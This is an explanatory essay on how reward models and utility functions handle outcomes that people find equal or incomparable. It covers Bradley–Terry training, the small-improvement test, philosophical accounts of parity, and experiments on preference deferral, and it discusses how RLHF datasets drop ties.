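# Equal and incomparable outcomes in learned utility functions and reward models

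## Four possible answers to a comparison, and what a single score can record

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Machine-learning engineers build something similar, called a reward model, when they want a system to behave in ways that people recognise as good but cannot easily write down as rules. They ask people to compare pairs of outputs, then use those judgements to fit a model that can score any output. They use the scores to train the system further or to choose which of several outputs a user sees. Here, "outcome" means whatever people are comparing, such as a chatbot's answer, a robot's trajectory (the sequence of situations it meets and actions it takes), or a state of the world.

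A system that keeps one number per outcome can only treat one outcome as better than, worse than or equal to another, because those are the only ways two numbers can compare. People sometimes give a fourth answer, that two outcomes are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe someone choosing between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedoms. Even after thinking about it for a long time, that person may decline to call either option better, without believing that the two are equally good.

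### The four answers

A single relation, "at least as good as", is enough to define all four answers. For outcomes x and y it yields two yes-or-no questions:

| Is x at least as good as y? | Is y at least as good as x? | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | x is better |
| no | yes | x is worse |
| yes | yes | x and y are equal |
| no | no | x and y are incomparable |

Two outcomes are equal if a person judges each to be at least as good as the other, and incomparable if the person makes neither judgement. Economists call the first case indifference. People may say "I have no preference" in both cases. The usual way to tell them apart is to improve one outcome slightly and ask again, as the next section describes.

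*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) uses these four labels for a setting in which an expert compares two trajectories and a system learns from the labels. They point out that an expert can fail to compare trajectories for different reasons. The request may be ambiguous or the data incomplete, in which case a clearer question might produce an answer. Or the expert may understand both trajectories but find that the objectives conflict, as speed and safety do in autonomous driving. Both the paper and the example below deal with conflict.

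Standard utility theory places two conditions on the relation. Transitivity requires that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. Completeness requires that, for every pair of outcomes, the answer to at least one of the two questions in the table is "yes", which rules out the last row.

For a finite list of outcomes, completeness and transitivity together guarantee a utility function. One such function scores each outcome by the number of outcomes on the list that it is at least as good as, including itself. If x is at least as good as y, then by transitivity x is also at least as good as every outcome counted for y, so x's score is no lower than y's. If x is strictly better, its score is higher, because x's count includes x and y's does not. Completeness ensures that every pair can be compared this way, so the order of the scores matches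 the order of the outcomes exactly. Only the order of the scores is meaningful at this stage, so scores of 1, 2 and 3 are equivalent to scores of 1, 20 and 3,000.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern extended the idea to gambles in the 1940s. They added two axioms about preferences between mixtures of gambles, and proved that anyone who satisfies all four axioms chooses as if maximising the average value of one utility function. Drago and colleagues trace the practice of learning a reward from human comparisons back to this theorem. That practice also inherited the theorem's assumption that preferences are complete.

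### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic method in three steps. Engineers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preference data and fit a reward model to it. Finally, they optimise the language model by sampling its answers and rating them with the reward model. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number.

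The most common kind rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that the chance of a judge preferring item i to item j is i's share of the two strengths combined. If r is the logarithm of the strength, the formula becomes

P(i preferred to j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A score gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

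Training works backwards from recorded choices to scores. For each pair, the engineers compute a penalty, or loss:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

The loss is about 0.05 if the model scores the chosen answer 3 points above the rejected one, about 0.69 if the scores are equal, and about 3.05 if the chosen answer is 3 points below. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over the dataset, which raises the scores of chosen answers and lowers those of rejected ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Because the formula uses only differences, adding 100 to every score would not change any prediction, and a score of 7 means nothing by itself. The same text calls a reward model a proxy and "not an absolute measurement device".

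The formula allows only two answers, that i wins or that j wins. Their probabilities add up to one, so none is left for "equal" or "incomparable". A gap of zero predicts that judges will split evenly between the two items, not that they will decline to pick. It also does not distinguish judges who found the items equally good from judges who could not compare them.

Data collection usually has the same gap. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, observe that people who label language model responses normally have to choose one of two and cannot report that the two are incomparable. The fourth answer is therefore missing from the data before anyone fits a model. Statisticians have extended the Bradley–Terry model to allow ties, the third answer, but not incomparability.

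### An example with four answers

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to stop taking a prescribed sleeping pill, and the chatbot drafts four answers. A rater scores each from 0 to 10 on two criteria, helpfulness and caution.

| Answer | What it contains | Helpfulness | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A full day-by-day schedule for cutting the dose, with no mention of risks | 10 | 0 |
| B | Warnings and advice to see a doctor, with no information on how to stop | 0 | 10 |
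| C | A general outline of how people taper off, with the main warnings | 4 | 4 |
| D | A vaguer outline, with fewer warnings | 3 | 3 |

The rater calls one answer at least as good as another when it scores at least as high on both criteria. C ranks above D because it scores 4 on both and D scores 3 on both. A is more helpful but less cautious than B, C and D, and B is more cautious but less helpful than C and D. Of the six pairs, the rater ranks one, finds five incomparable and calls none equal.

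Adding the two columns would give A and B 10 points each, C 8 and D 6, so every pair would be ranked or equal. But this assumes that a point of caution is worth exactly a point of helpfulness, and the rater has not accepted that rate or any other. The rater's judgements are incomplete, but they aren't confused, because they are transitive and follow from a rule that anyone can state and check.

### Why no single score can record the example

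If each of the four answers gets one number, and a higher number means "better", then C's number must be higher than D's because C beats D. That comparison does not determine A's number.

One option is to give incomparable answers the same score. A is incomparable to both C and D, so A = C and A = D. But then C = D, which contradicts the only ranking the rater made.

The other option is to give incomparable answers different scores. Anyone who reads the scores will then conclude that the higher-scoring answer is better, even though nobody judged it to be.

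Mixing the two options doesn't help. A's number can match C's or D's but not both, so A must be ranked strictly above or below at least one of them. The same holds for B. Any set of scores that keeps C above D therefore invents at least two rankings and records the remaining incomparable pairs as ties, which is also wrong. Giving A, B and C the same number and D a lower one keeps the invented rankings to two, but gets only one pair in six right. The counting method from earlier does no better. A, B and D each score 1, because each is at least as good as itself only, and C scores 2, which places it above A and B even though the rater found it incomparable to both.

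The trouble is that if two numbers both equal a third, they must equal each other. Incomparability doesn't work this way, since C and D are both incomparable to A yet easy to compare with each other.

Reading scores with a threshold lets them express some incomparability, but not as much as two conflicting criteria routinely produce. Suppose a gap counts as "better" only if it exceeds some threshold, say 1 point, and smaller gaps count as "incomparable". This gets around the proof for the four answers in the example, since scores of 1.5 for C, 0 for D, and 0.75 for both A and B classify every pair correctly. But it fails if the chatbot drafts a fifth answer that scores 5 on both criteria. The new answer beats C and C beats D, so the new answer's score must be more than two thresholds above D's. But A is incomparable to both the new answer and D, so A's score must be within one threshold of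 each, which would put those two at most two thresholds apart.

### Early doubts about completeness, and two remedies

Doubts about completeness date from the start of modern utility theory. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that a person may not always be able to decide which of two alternatives to prefer. They thought a theory without completeness was possible and would lead to a utility with many dimensions, but they found this more complicated and less satisfactory and did not pursue it.

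Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, built a theory that parallels theirs but drops the assumption. Aumann thought completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. Like the others, it describes real people inaccurately, but Aumann also found it hard to accept as a standard for rational people. In one of Aumann's examples, a person prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, but prefers the lottery if the odds are swapped. That person may be quite unwilling to name the exact odds at which the cocoa and the lottery become equal, and it is not obvious that rationality requires them to. Aumann showed that such preferences still have a utility function. If x is better than y, x has the higher utility, but the converse no longer holds. For the four chatbot answers, any scores that put C above D would meet this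 weaker condition, whatever A and B scored.

Whether people have incomplete preferences is partly an empirical question, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments from 2019 and 2023 that found such preferences. They conclude that a utility function at best approximates what a person prefers. They also grant that it is usefully compact. It stores many comparisons in a small space and extends to cases nobody has compared yet.

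There are two ways to keep the fourth answer. One is to store the ordering with its gaps. In the chatbot example, this means recording that C beats D and leaving the other five pairs unranked. This is easy with four responses, but with millions, a list of comparisons takes up a great deal of space and, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn, offers little guidance on new cases.

The other remedy is to use several utility functions and to call x at least as good as y exactly when x scores at least as high on every one of them. The example already has this form, with helpfulness and caution as the two functions. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2001) proved that a set of utility functions can represent any person's preferences over gambles if those preferences satisfy the standard axioms other than completeness.

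Both remedies run into the same difficulty when a system has to produce an output. A chatbot must send one answer, and the usual training methods require one number for each answer they sample. The rater's ordering rules out D because C is better, but it provides no grounds for choosing among A, B and C. Adding the two criteria puts A and B joint first, then C, then D. Ranking each answer by the lower of its two scores puts C first, D second, and A and B joint last, so D ranks above A and B even though the rater prefers C to D and no answer to A or B. Both rankings keep C above D, the only comparison the rater made, but the rest of each ranking comes from the rule used to combine the scores.

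## How to tell equal outcomes from incomparable ones

The small-improvement test helps to show whether a rater with "no preference" between two chatbot answers finds them equal or cannot rank them. It has three steps:

1. Ask the person to compare x and y, and check that they call neither one better.
2. Improve x slightly to make x⁺, and check that they prefer x⁺ to x.
3. Ask them to compare x⁺ with y.

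If x and y were equal, x⁺ would have to be better than y. Since x⁺ is at least as good as x, and x is at least as good as y, x⁺ is at least as good as y by transitivity. But y can't also be at least as good as x⁺, because then x, being equal to y, would be too, which contradicts step 2. So if a person does not prefer x⁺ to y at step 3, x and y were not equal for that person at step 1.

In the sleeping-pill example, answer A is a full schedule with no warnings (10 for helpfulness, 0 for caution) and answer B is all warnings with no schedule (0 and 10). Adding one line of warning to A gives a new answer, A⁺, which scores 10 and 1. The rater prefers A⁺ to A but still won't rank A⁺ against B, which remains far more cautious, so A and B were not equal. By contrast, the rater calls A equal to A′, a rewording of A with the same two scores. The extra line of warning breaks this tie, because the rater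 prefers A⁺ to A′.

A win at step 3 is less conclusive than a failure to win, because a large improvement can make A beat B even if the two were incomparable. For example, if the chatbot copied all of B's warnings into A, the result would score 10 on both criteria and beat B. The improvement therefore has to be small, and even then a win is only evidence that A and B were equal.

Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, called this the Small-Improvement Argument, but the argument is older. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Leonard Savage's 1954 work contains a hint of it, and a 1958 paper by R. Duncan Luce, who credited Howard Raiffa, contains a version. Ronald de Sousa discussed it in 1974. In the best-known example, from Joseph Raz in 1986, a person could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist and thinks neither career better. A slightly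 improved legal career still does not seem better than the musical one.

The test assumes transitivity. *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* objects that the test counts against completeness only if one already has a reason to trust transitivity more. Someone convinced that any two options are comparable could instead conclude that x and y are equal and give up transitivity. The objection has some force for people whose judgements are rough, for instance because they overlook tiny differences. Step 2 partly guards against this by requiring that the person notice and value the improvement. The objection does not apply to the rater in the example, whose rule (at least as high on both criteria) is transitive by construction.

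### Why the improved option might not win

Philosophers who accept the judgements in Raz's example disagree about what explains them, and they also use different terms. Many call two options "incommensurable" when neither is better and they are not equal, and reserve "incomparable" for the stronger claim that no positive relation of value holds between them.

Raz made the stronger claim. Chang thinks that such options can still be comparable, through a fourth relation, being "on a par". Chang's argument starts with Mozart and Michelangelo, who seem neither equal nor ranked in creativity. It then considers a series of sculptors that begins with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. Chang holds that a small difference in one respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable,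 so Mozart must also be comparable with each earlier sculptor, including Michelangelo. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, replies that the argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable with". It resembles the old puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to destroy a heap, although removing enough of them does. Boot also rejects parity and sides with Raz.

This dispute hardly affects what a learned model should store. Whether two outcomes are incomparable in Raz's sense or on a par, neither is at least as good as the other, so the model's ordering should leave the pair unranked. The dispute does affect the advice about choosing between them. For Chang, parity can justify choosing either option, while true incomparability rules out an objectively rational choice.

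John Broome and others attribute the difficulty to vagueness in the word "better". Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, even when we know exactly how many hairs they have. "Better" may have borderline cases of the same kind. If so, the first career is better, the second is better, or they are equally good, but it is indeterminate which.

Broome argued that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. Suppose the chatbot keeps adding warnings to A until the result is clearly better than B, and suppose the early versions are incomparable with B. The point at which the versions become better than B is presumably vague. So for some version, it is false that B is better, but neither true nor false that the version is better. Broome's "collapsing principle" implies that such a version is simply better than B, which would make the boundary sharp. But "better" is obviously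 vague, so Broome rejects incomparability and keeps the vagueness. Several philosophers have offered counterexamples to the principle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges that they weaken the argument. The vagueness reading can survive without the principle, because its defenders also argue that it is simpler, given that everyone already accepts that words are vague.

If they are right, each way of making "better" precise gives a complete ranking, and a single reward function is an arbitrary choice among many. A model could keep several of these functions and treat x as definitely better than y only when all of them rank x higher. This is formally the same as the set of utility functions that Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok used for incomplete preferences, so an engineer could build it without settling the philosophical question.

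A ranking might also exist without the person knowing it. Flanigan and Halstead (2018), in *The Small Improvement Argument, Epistemicism, and Incomparability*, ask whether St Paul's Cathedral or the Eiffel Tower is more impressive. Neither seems more impressive, and slightly improving St Paul's does not seem to change that. They defend the view that such things are comparable and that "more impressive" has a sharp boundary nobody can locate. On this view, the improvement does not settle the comparison because it is small relative to the person's uncertainty, and the two buildings could even be equal without anyone knowing.

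When the problem is ignorance, a learned model needs one score per outcome, with an accurate margin of error, and more data. More information may help a rater who hesitates because a drug is unfamiliar, but not one torn between helpfulness and caution. Drago and colleagues observe that practical systems discard both kinds of hesitation without distinguishing them.

### Choices from different menus

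The small-improvement test relies on what people say. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, showed that an observer may be able to separate the two cases from choices alone. They assume that a person offered a menu is willing to take any option that nothing else on the menu beats. Two equal options then stand or fall together. Whenever both are on the menu, the person accepts both or rejects both. Two incomparable options can come apart, as some of the rater's choices show:

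| Menu | Answers the rater accepts |
|---|---|
| A, D | A and D |
| A, C, D | A and C |
| A, B | A and B |
| A, A⁺, B | A⁺ and B |

D is acceptable when the only alternative is A. Adding C makes D unacceptable, because C scores higher than D on both criteria, but A remains acceptable. If A and D were equal, adding C would make both unacceptable.

The rater's choices can show that A and B are incomparable rather than equal only once the improved answer A⁺ is added. Among the original four answers, none beats A or B, so the rater accepts both from every menu that contains them, and they look equal. Eliaz and Ok exclude such cases with a condition they call regularity, which requires that for every incomparable pair, some third option is better or worse than one member and incomparable to the other. A⁺ meets this condition for A and B because it beats A and is incomparable to B.

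Gerasimou (2021), in *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab*, points out that always accepting A and its rewording A′ together is equally consistent with finding them equal and with finding them incomparable but ranking both the same way against everything else. Regularity rules out the second possibility only by assumption, and no further choices from menus could rule it out.

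Under Gerasimou's preferred rule, people choose only if some option is at least as good as everything else on the menu, and otherwise they defer. A rater following this rule accepts both A and A′ from a menu of those two, but defers when the menu is A and B. When two equal options are on the same menu, the rater again accepts both or neither, and the rater never picks one of two incomparable options when the other is available. Using this rule requires an interface that lets people skip a menu.

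Gerasimou tested both rules on 273 people, who each saw 50 menus of gift-card bundles and could pick more than one bundle from a menu. About half could also defer. Ordinary utility maximisation fitted 35% of participants closely and better than the other rules, and one of the two rules for incomplete preferences did so for 21%. None of the three closely fitted the rest. Nineteen people best matched the rule that Eliaz and Ok assume, but only six of them had preferences regular enough for the test to work. Of the 38 who best matched the deferral rule, 30 showed both equal and incomparable pairs. The deferral rule looks more useful in practice, though both groups are small.

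Both rules assume that people choose consistently, but raters often do not. *Indecisiveness and stochastic choice* (2022) adapts Eliaz and Ok's method to choices with a random element, which are closer to the labels used to train reward models.

### How often people cannot rank two options

In 1992, psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir wrote about people putting off hard choices. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) quote a story that Tversky and Shafir later told with Itamar Simonson about Thomas Schelling. Schelling went to buy an encyclopaedia, found two attractive ones, could not decide between them and bought neither. If the shop had stocked only one of them, he would happily have bought it.

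A person may walk away from a choice because they cannot compare the options, but also because they want to avoid effort or wait for something better. In 2006 the economists Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer made deferral more informative by offering a small bonus for committing. Their participants could commit to a lottery, commit to a sum of cash, or keep both open without the bonus and decide a week later. Someone who found the lottery and the cash equal should commit and take the bonus, so giving it up suggests that they could not rank the two. Participants did give up the bonus to postpone, but some may have expected to think more clearly a week later, which would favour the view that they had a preference but did not yet know it.

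Costa-Gomes and colleagues offered people menus of two to five headsets. One group had to choose from every menu. The other could answer "I'm not choosing now", but if that menu later determined their prize, deferring cost them £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second. Of the 154 people who could defer, 35% did so at least once, and they deferred on about 12 of the 26 menus. The rule "choose only if something is at least as good as everything else" described 81% of these people better than utility maximisation did, and described 30% of them perfectly.

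Missing information about the headsets does not seem to explain the deferrals. In the first experiment, people could try the headsets before making a final choice, which gave them a reason to wait. In the second experiment, they deferred about as often even though they could not try the headsets first.

People who could defer also contradicted themselves less, though much of the gap arises because anyone who skips menus has fewer chances to be inconsistent. Among those who could defer, 71% made choices with no cycles (such as picking one headset over another in one menu and reversing that choice in the next), compared with 57% of those who had to choose. When the researchers subtracted the share of purely random choosers who would have looked consistent on the same menus, the figures were 61% and 57%.

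In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) let participants choose between a lottery with known odds and a bet with unknown odds, or leave the choice to a random device. About half used the device more than once, in a pattern that conflicts with models combining complete preferences and one further common axiom. Some people may enjoy leaving things to chance, so a later experiment put a small price on the device. Among those who used it repeatedly, half were never willing to pay and about a third always were. Cettolin and Riedl took those who never paid to have incomplete preferences and those who always paid to like randomising. They also rule out distorted views of probability, mistakes, and the kind of intransitive indifference that would undermine a small-improvement test.

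The study whose answer options most closely match better, worse, equal and incomparable is *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022). Nielsen and Rigotti asked 639 people online to compare simple gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. People could answer that the first gamble ranked higher, that the second did, that the two ranked "exactly the same", or "I don't know". An algorithm used the first three kinds of answer to estimate each person's tastes and pick a gamble for them, so people had a reason to answer "I don't know" when a guess might mislead the algorithm.

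Of these participants, 39% answered "I don't know" at least once, but only about 3% of all comparisons received that answer. "Exactly the same" was slightly more common, at 4.5%.

People used the two answers differently. When a gamble appeared next to an identical copy, 93% ranked the two the same and under 1% answered "I don't know". Payoffs were also further apart, on average, in pairs that drew "I don't know" than in pairs people called the same. Nielsen and Rigotti then hid some of the payoffs from 200 new participants. In the table below, each gamble pays the first amount if the word is not a verb and the second if it is. The letters x and y stand for unknown sums between $0 and $20.

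| Comparison | One ranks higher | Exactly the same | I don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| ($14, x) and ($14, x) | 5% | 93% | 3% |
| ($14, x) and ($8, x) | 94% | 4% | 3% |
| ($14, x) and ($14, y) | 13% | 51% | 36% |
| Two gambles hidden behind long formulas | 46% | 6% | 48% |

People answered the first two rows easily even though some payoffs were hidden, and "I don't know" became common when the missing sums mattered. This is good evidence that people use the label sensibly. But the hesitation in the last two rows comes from missing facts and hard arithmetic, so it doesn't measure how often values conflict.

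The main experiment offers a better check on the ignorance reading. People might have answered "I don't know" because they were unsure how likely a verb was. But when Nielsen and Rigotti reran the experiment with stated odds, 37% of participants still used the answer at least once, compared with 39% originally, so uncertainty about the odds explains little of its use. Participants may still not have known their own attitude to risk, and the experiment cannot distinguish this from having no settled attitude.

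The same 639 people also made the comparisons with only two answers allowed, either before or after the four-answer round. When they stated a clear preference in the four-answer round, they chose the other gamble in the two-answer round 14% of the time. These reversals were more common on pairs for which other people more often answered "I don't know", with correlations of about 0.8. If every reversal is a sign of hidden incompleteness, 98% of participants had incomplete preferences. That is probably an overestimate, since changes in attention or mood could also cause reversals, and Nielsen and Rigotti accept that they cannot distinguish incompleteness from random variation in choice with their data.

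Estimates of how common incomparability is depend heavily on what researchers count. In earlier experiments that Nielsen and Rigotti review, about 10% of participants showed indecision when "I do not know" meant that the experimenter would choose for them. In another study, 87% marked themselves unsure at least once on a list of choices between a lottery and rising sums of cash. For someone training a reward model, the share of comparisons that people can't rank matters more than the share of people who are ever unsure. On simple gambles, that share of comparisons was small enough for Nielsen and Rigotti to conclude that forced choices approximate people's preferences fairly well. They expect more incomplete preferences when options differ in more ways, as two chatbot answers usually do.

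### Testing a language model's own preferences

Researchers can test whether a language model's stated preferences are complete by asking it the same questions. The permitted answers matter as much as they do with people. A prompt that accepts only "A" or "B" will produce a winner for every pair, so a full set of answers is no evidence of completeness. Repeating the prompt helps only a little, because an even split between A and B could reflect a tie, an incomparable pair, or a habit of favouring whichever option comes first.

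A more informative test would offer all four answers and include some identical pairs, to check that the model uses "equal" correctly. For each pair that the model leaves unranked, the researchers would then improve one option slightly and ask again. They would also have to vary the wording and order of the options, because incomparability requires at least a stable answer of "neither is better". Even a model that passes might only be imitating the way people talk about hard choices, so its choices from larger menus would be worth checking for the same pattern.

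## What reward-model training does with pairs people cannot compare

Suppose an engineer training a reward model shows the rater two of the sleeping-pill answers: A, the full schedule (10 for helpfulness, 0 for caution), and C, the general outline (4 for each). The rater can't rank them, but the Bradley–Terry loss requires a winner. Engineers usually make the rater pick anyway, record half a win for each answer, or leave the pair out of the training data.

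### From the rater's screen to the training data

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, treated "equal" and "incomparable" differently. Their contractors watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, of simulated robots or Atari games. They could choose either clip, "tie" or "can't tell". The researchers stored each comparison with two weights, μ₁ and μ₂, that add up to one. A clear choice put all the weight on the winner, and a tie put ½ on each clip. They left "can't tell" out of the database. The loss for a stored pair was

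loss = −μ₁ log σ(r₁ − r₂) − μ₂ log σ(r₂ − r₁).

For a tie, this loss is smallest when the two scores are equal, so training moves them closer together. A "can't tell" answer has no effect on any score.

Dropping those pairs probably did little harm in that setting. The instructions reserved "can't tell" for clips that a contractor did not understand or found hard to evaluate, such as when a pendulum had swung off the screen. They also ranked the criteria in advance. For the hopping robot, moving right came first and height only broke ties, so few contractors would have faced a conflict between the two. The rater in the example, by contrast, understands both A and C but has no ranking of helpfulness and caution to follow.

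Developers of language models often remove the tie option too. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that has no midpoint. In the eight-point case, as in others, the developers reduced the answers to a win or loss before training. Lambert also calls data collection one of the most opaque parts of the process. As of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

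The largest recent public datasets come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer project. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) asked people whether one response was slightly better, better or much better than the other. Raters could reject both as invalid but could not call them equally good, because the team wanted to discourage neutral answers and make people look harder at small differences. Three to five people judged each pair, and the team averaged the three most similar scores and rounded the result. They dropped 10% of the tasks because even those three scores were too far apart. They also excluded from training another 22% of samples, whose scores averaged out to zero, because they considered the preference too uncertain. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) followed nearly the same procedure for more than 40,000 pairs, and published the zero-average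 pairs without training on them.

These pipelines require raters to choose, then discard some of the results. If three raters split two to one over A and C, and all call the difference slight, the average rounds to zero and the pair is left out of training. If all three happen to pick A, the pair is used in training as a preference for A.

Other researchers let people report ties and then discard them. *ResponseRank* (2025), which presents a method for learning how strong preferences are, left ties out of both training and evaluation, although they made up 26% of the annotations. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbots to use what they remember about them, collected 821 usable judgements. Its main experiments used only the 291 clear preferences, excluding ties and "slightly better" answers. Discarding ties can also exaggerate the differences between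 models in an evaluation. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two models' answers, and found a median tie rate of 21% among closely matched models. Counting each tie as half a vote reduced the estimated margins between the closest models.

Researchers still use the half-and-half label to train robots. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) labels a tie 0.5 and uses the same kind of loss as in 2017. It trains several reward "experts" because people judge a robot's movements by different criteria, but then blends the experts' outputs into one score.

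Giving annotators an extra option does not necessarily let them report that two answers are incomparable. In an audit for *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators could choose "Tie" or "Both bad / cannot judge". The second label covers wrong and malformed answers as well as items that nobody can judge reliably. A rater who thinks that A and C are each better in their own way has no fitting label.

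Tests of reward models can exclude such pairs too. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of long research reports. In the part that gives each report four quality scores, it keeps only the comparisons in which at least three of the four scores rank the two reports in the same order as the average does. This makes the correct answers more dependable, but it removes the most evenly balanced conflicts, so a reward model's accuracy on the remaining pairs is weak evidence of how it would handle A and C.

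Suppose an engineer gives all six pairs of the four chatbot answers equal weight, records C as the winner over D, and marks the five incomparable pairs half-and-half. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put C about 1.06 points above D, with A and B halfway between them. The model predicts that the rater will pick C over D only 74% of the time, although the rater is certain about that pair. It also predicts 63% for C over A and 63% for A over D, two rankings the rater never made. If the engineer discards the five incomparable pairs instead, the data for this prompt contain only C's win over D. The reward model still scores A and B, but those scores depend on what it learned from other prompts.

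### Why a forced choice looks like noise

Forcing a choice has a subtler effect, which Benavoli and colleagues model in their Lemma 4. They assume a fully rational person with two utility functions, u₁ and u₂. When forced to choose between incomparable options, the person weights u₁ by w and u₂ by 1 − w, adds them, and picks the option with the higher total. People can't apply exactly the same weight every time, so the person draws a new w for each comparison.

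The weights come from a Beta distribution, a standard distribution over numbers between 0 and 1, specified here by the mean weight t and a strength s. The higher s is, the more tightly the weights cluster around t.

For options x and y, let Δ₁ be x's lead over y on the first utility and Δ₂ its lead on the second. Either can be negative. The person picks x if wΔ₁ + (1 − w)Δ₂ is above zero. For large s, the chance of this is approximately

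P(x chosen over y) ≈ Φ( [tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂] / [τ |Δ₁ − Δ₂|] ), where τ = √(t(1 − t)/s).

- Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. It turns 0 into 50%, 1 into about 84% and 2 into about 98%.
- The top of the fraction is x's average lead, using the mean weight t.
- τ is roughly the standard deviation of the weight, so it measures how much the person's trade-off varies from one choice to the next.
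- |Δ₁ − Δ₂| measures how far the two utilities disagree about the size of x's lead. If they agree exactly, changing the weight changes nothing. If one favours x and the other favours y, a small change in weight can reverse the choice.

In the chatbot example, helpfulness is the first utility and caution the second, and the weight has a mean of 0.5 and a strength of 25. Then τ = √(0.25/25) = 0.1, so about two thirds of the weights fall between 0.4 and 0.6. The table below also includes A⁺, the version of A with one added line of warning, which scores 10 on helpfulness and 1 on caution.

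| Comparison | Lead on helpfulness | Lead on caution | Average lead | τ × disagreement | How often the rater picks the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | 6 | −4 | 1 | 1 | 84% |
| C over D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | always |
| A over D | 7 | −3 | 2 | 1 | 98% |
| A over B | 10 | −10 | 0 | 2 | 50% |
| A⁺ over A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | always |
| A⁺ over B | 10 | −9 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 60% |

A leads C by an average of 1 point, and C leads D by the same amount. But C beats D at every weight, while A beats C only when the weight on helpfulness is above 0.4. (For C over D, the fraction's denominator is zero, so the answer comes directly from the rule for choosing.) An engineer who sees only the choices will conclude that the rater is reliable about C and D but makes mistakes about A and C. Benavoli and colleagues describe this as a rational person who appears boundedly rational, and whose apparent noise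 depends on the pair.

### Why no Bradley–Terry scores fit these choices

In a Bradley–Terry model, score gaps add up, so A's lead over D must equal A's lead over C plus C's lead over D. To predict 84% for A over C, the model needs a gap of about 1.67. To predict 98% for A over D, it needs about 3.76. That leaves 2.09 for C over D, which corresponds to 89%, but the rater picks C every time. Predicting 100% would require an infinite gap between C and D, which would make the gap between A and D infinite too.

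A different S-shaped curve would not help. In any model where a wider score gap means a more reliable choice, someone who usually picks A over C and C over D must pick A over D at least as often as they make either of those choices. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) calls this condition strong transitivity and cites a review that found people frequently violate it. The rater violates it by always picking C over D but picking A over D only 98% of the time. Assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues did, would not help either, because it adds the same noise to every pair, while the rater's apparent noise differs from pair to pair.

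The size of the error depends on the pairs. With equal numbers of labels for A–C, C–D and A–D, the best-fitting scores predict 82%, 98% and nearly 100%, each off by only about two percentage points. For A⁺, A and B, each prediction is off by about fifteen. The model predicts that A⁺ beats A 85% of the time instead of 100%, A beats B 35% instead of 50%, and A⁺ beats B 75% instead of 60%. The small-improvement test therefore still gives some evidence that A and B are not equal, even when people are forced to choose. If they were equal, A⁺ would beat B about as reliably as it beats A.

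He and Natenzon study models that divide the utility gap between two options by a measure of how different the options are. Lemma 4 has nearly the same form, since its divisor grows with the difference in how two answers balance helpfulness and caution. Its divisor is zero for C and D, though, while theirs is never zero for two different options. In one of their examples, a 1969 experiment, prison inmates in Michigan tried to pick the larger of two rectangles. For the same difference in area, the inmates were right 85% of the time when the shapes were similar and 67% when the shapes were not. One rectangle was larger, so this pattern of choices can come from difficult comparisons as well as incomparable ones.

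They can also come from pooling different people's answers. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) discusses a snack experiment in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. No single set of scores can produce these figures, but a group of people can, even if each person has a complete and consistent ranking, because some always prefer chocolate and others always prefer fruit. Si found that differences between people explained the results of this experiment, and of another about images, better than difficulty of comparison did.

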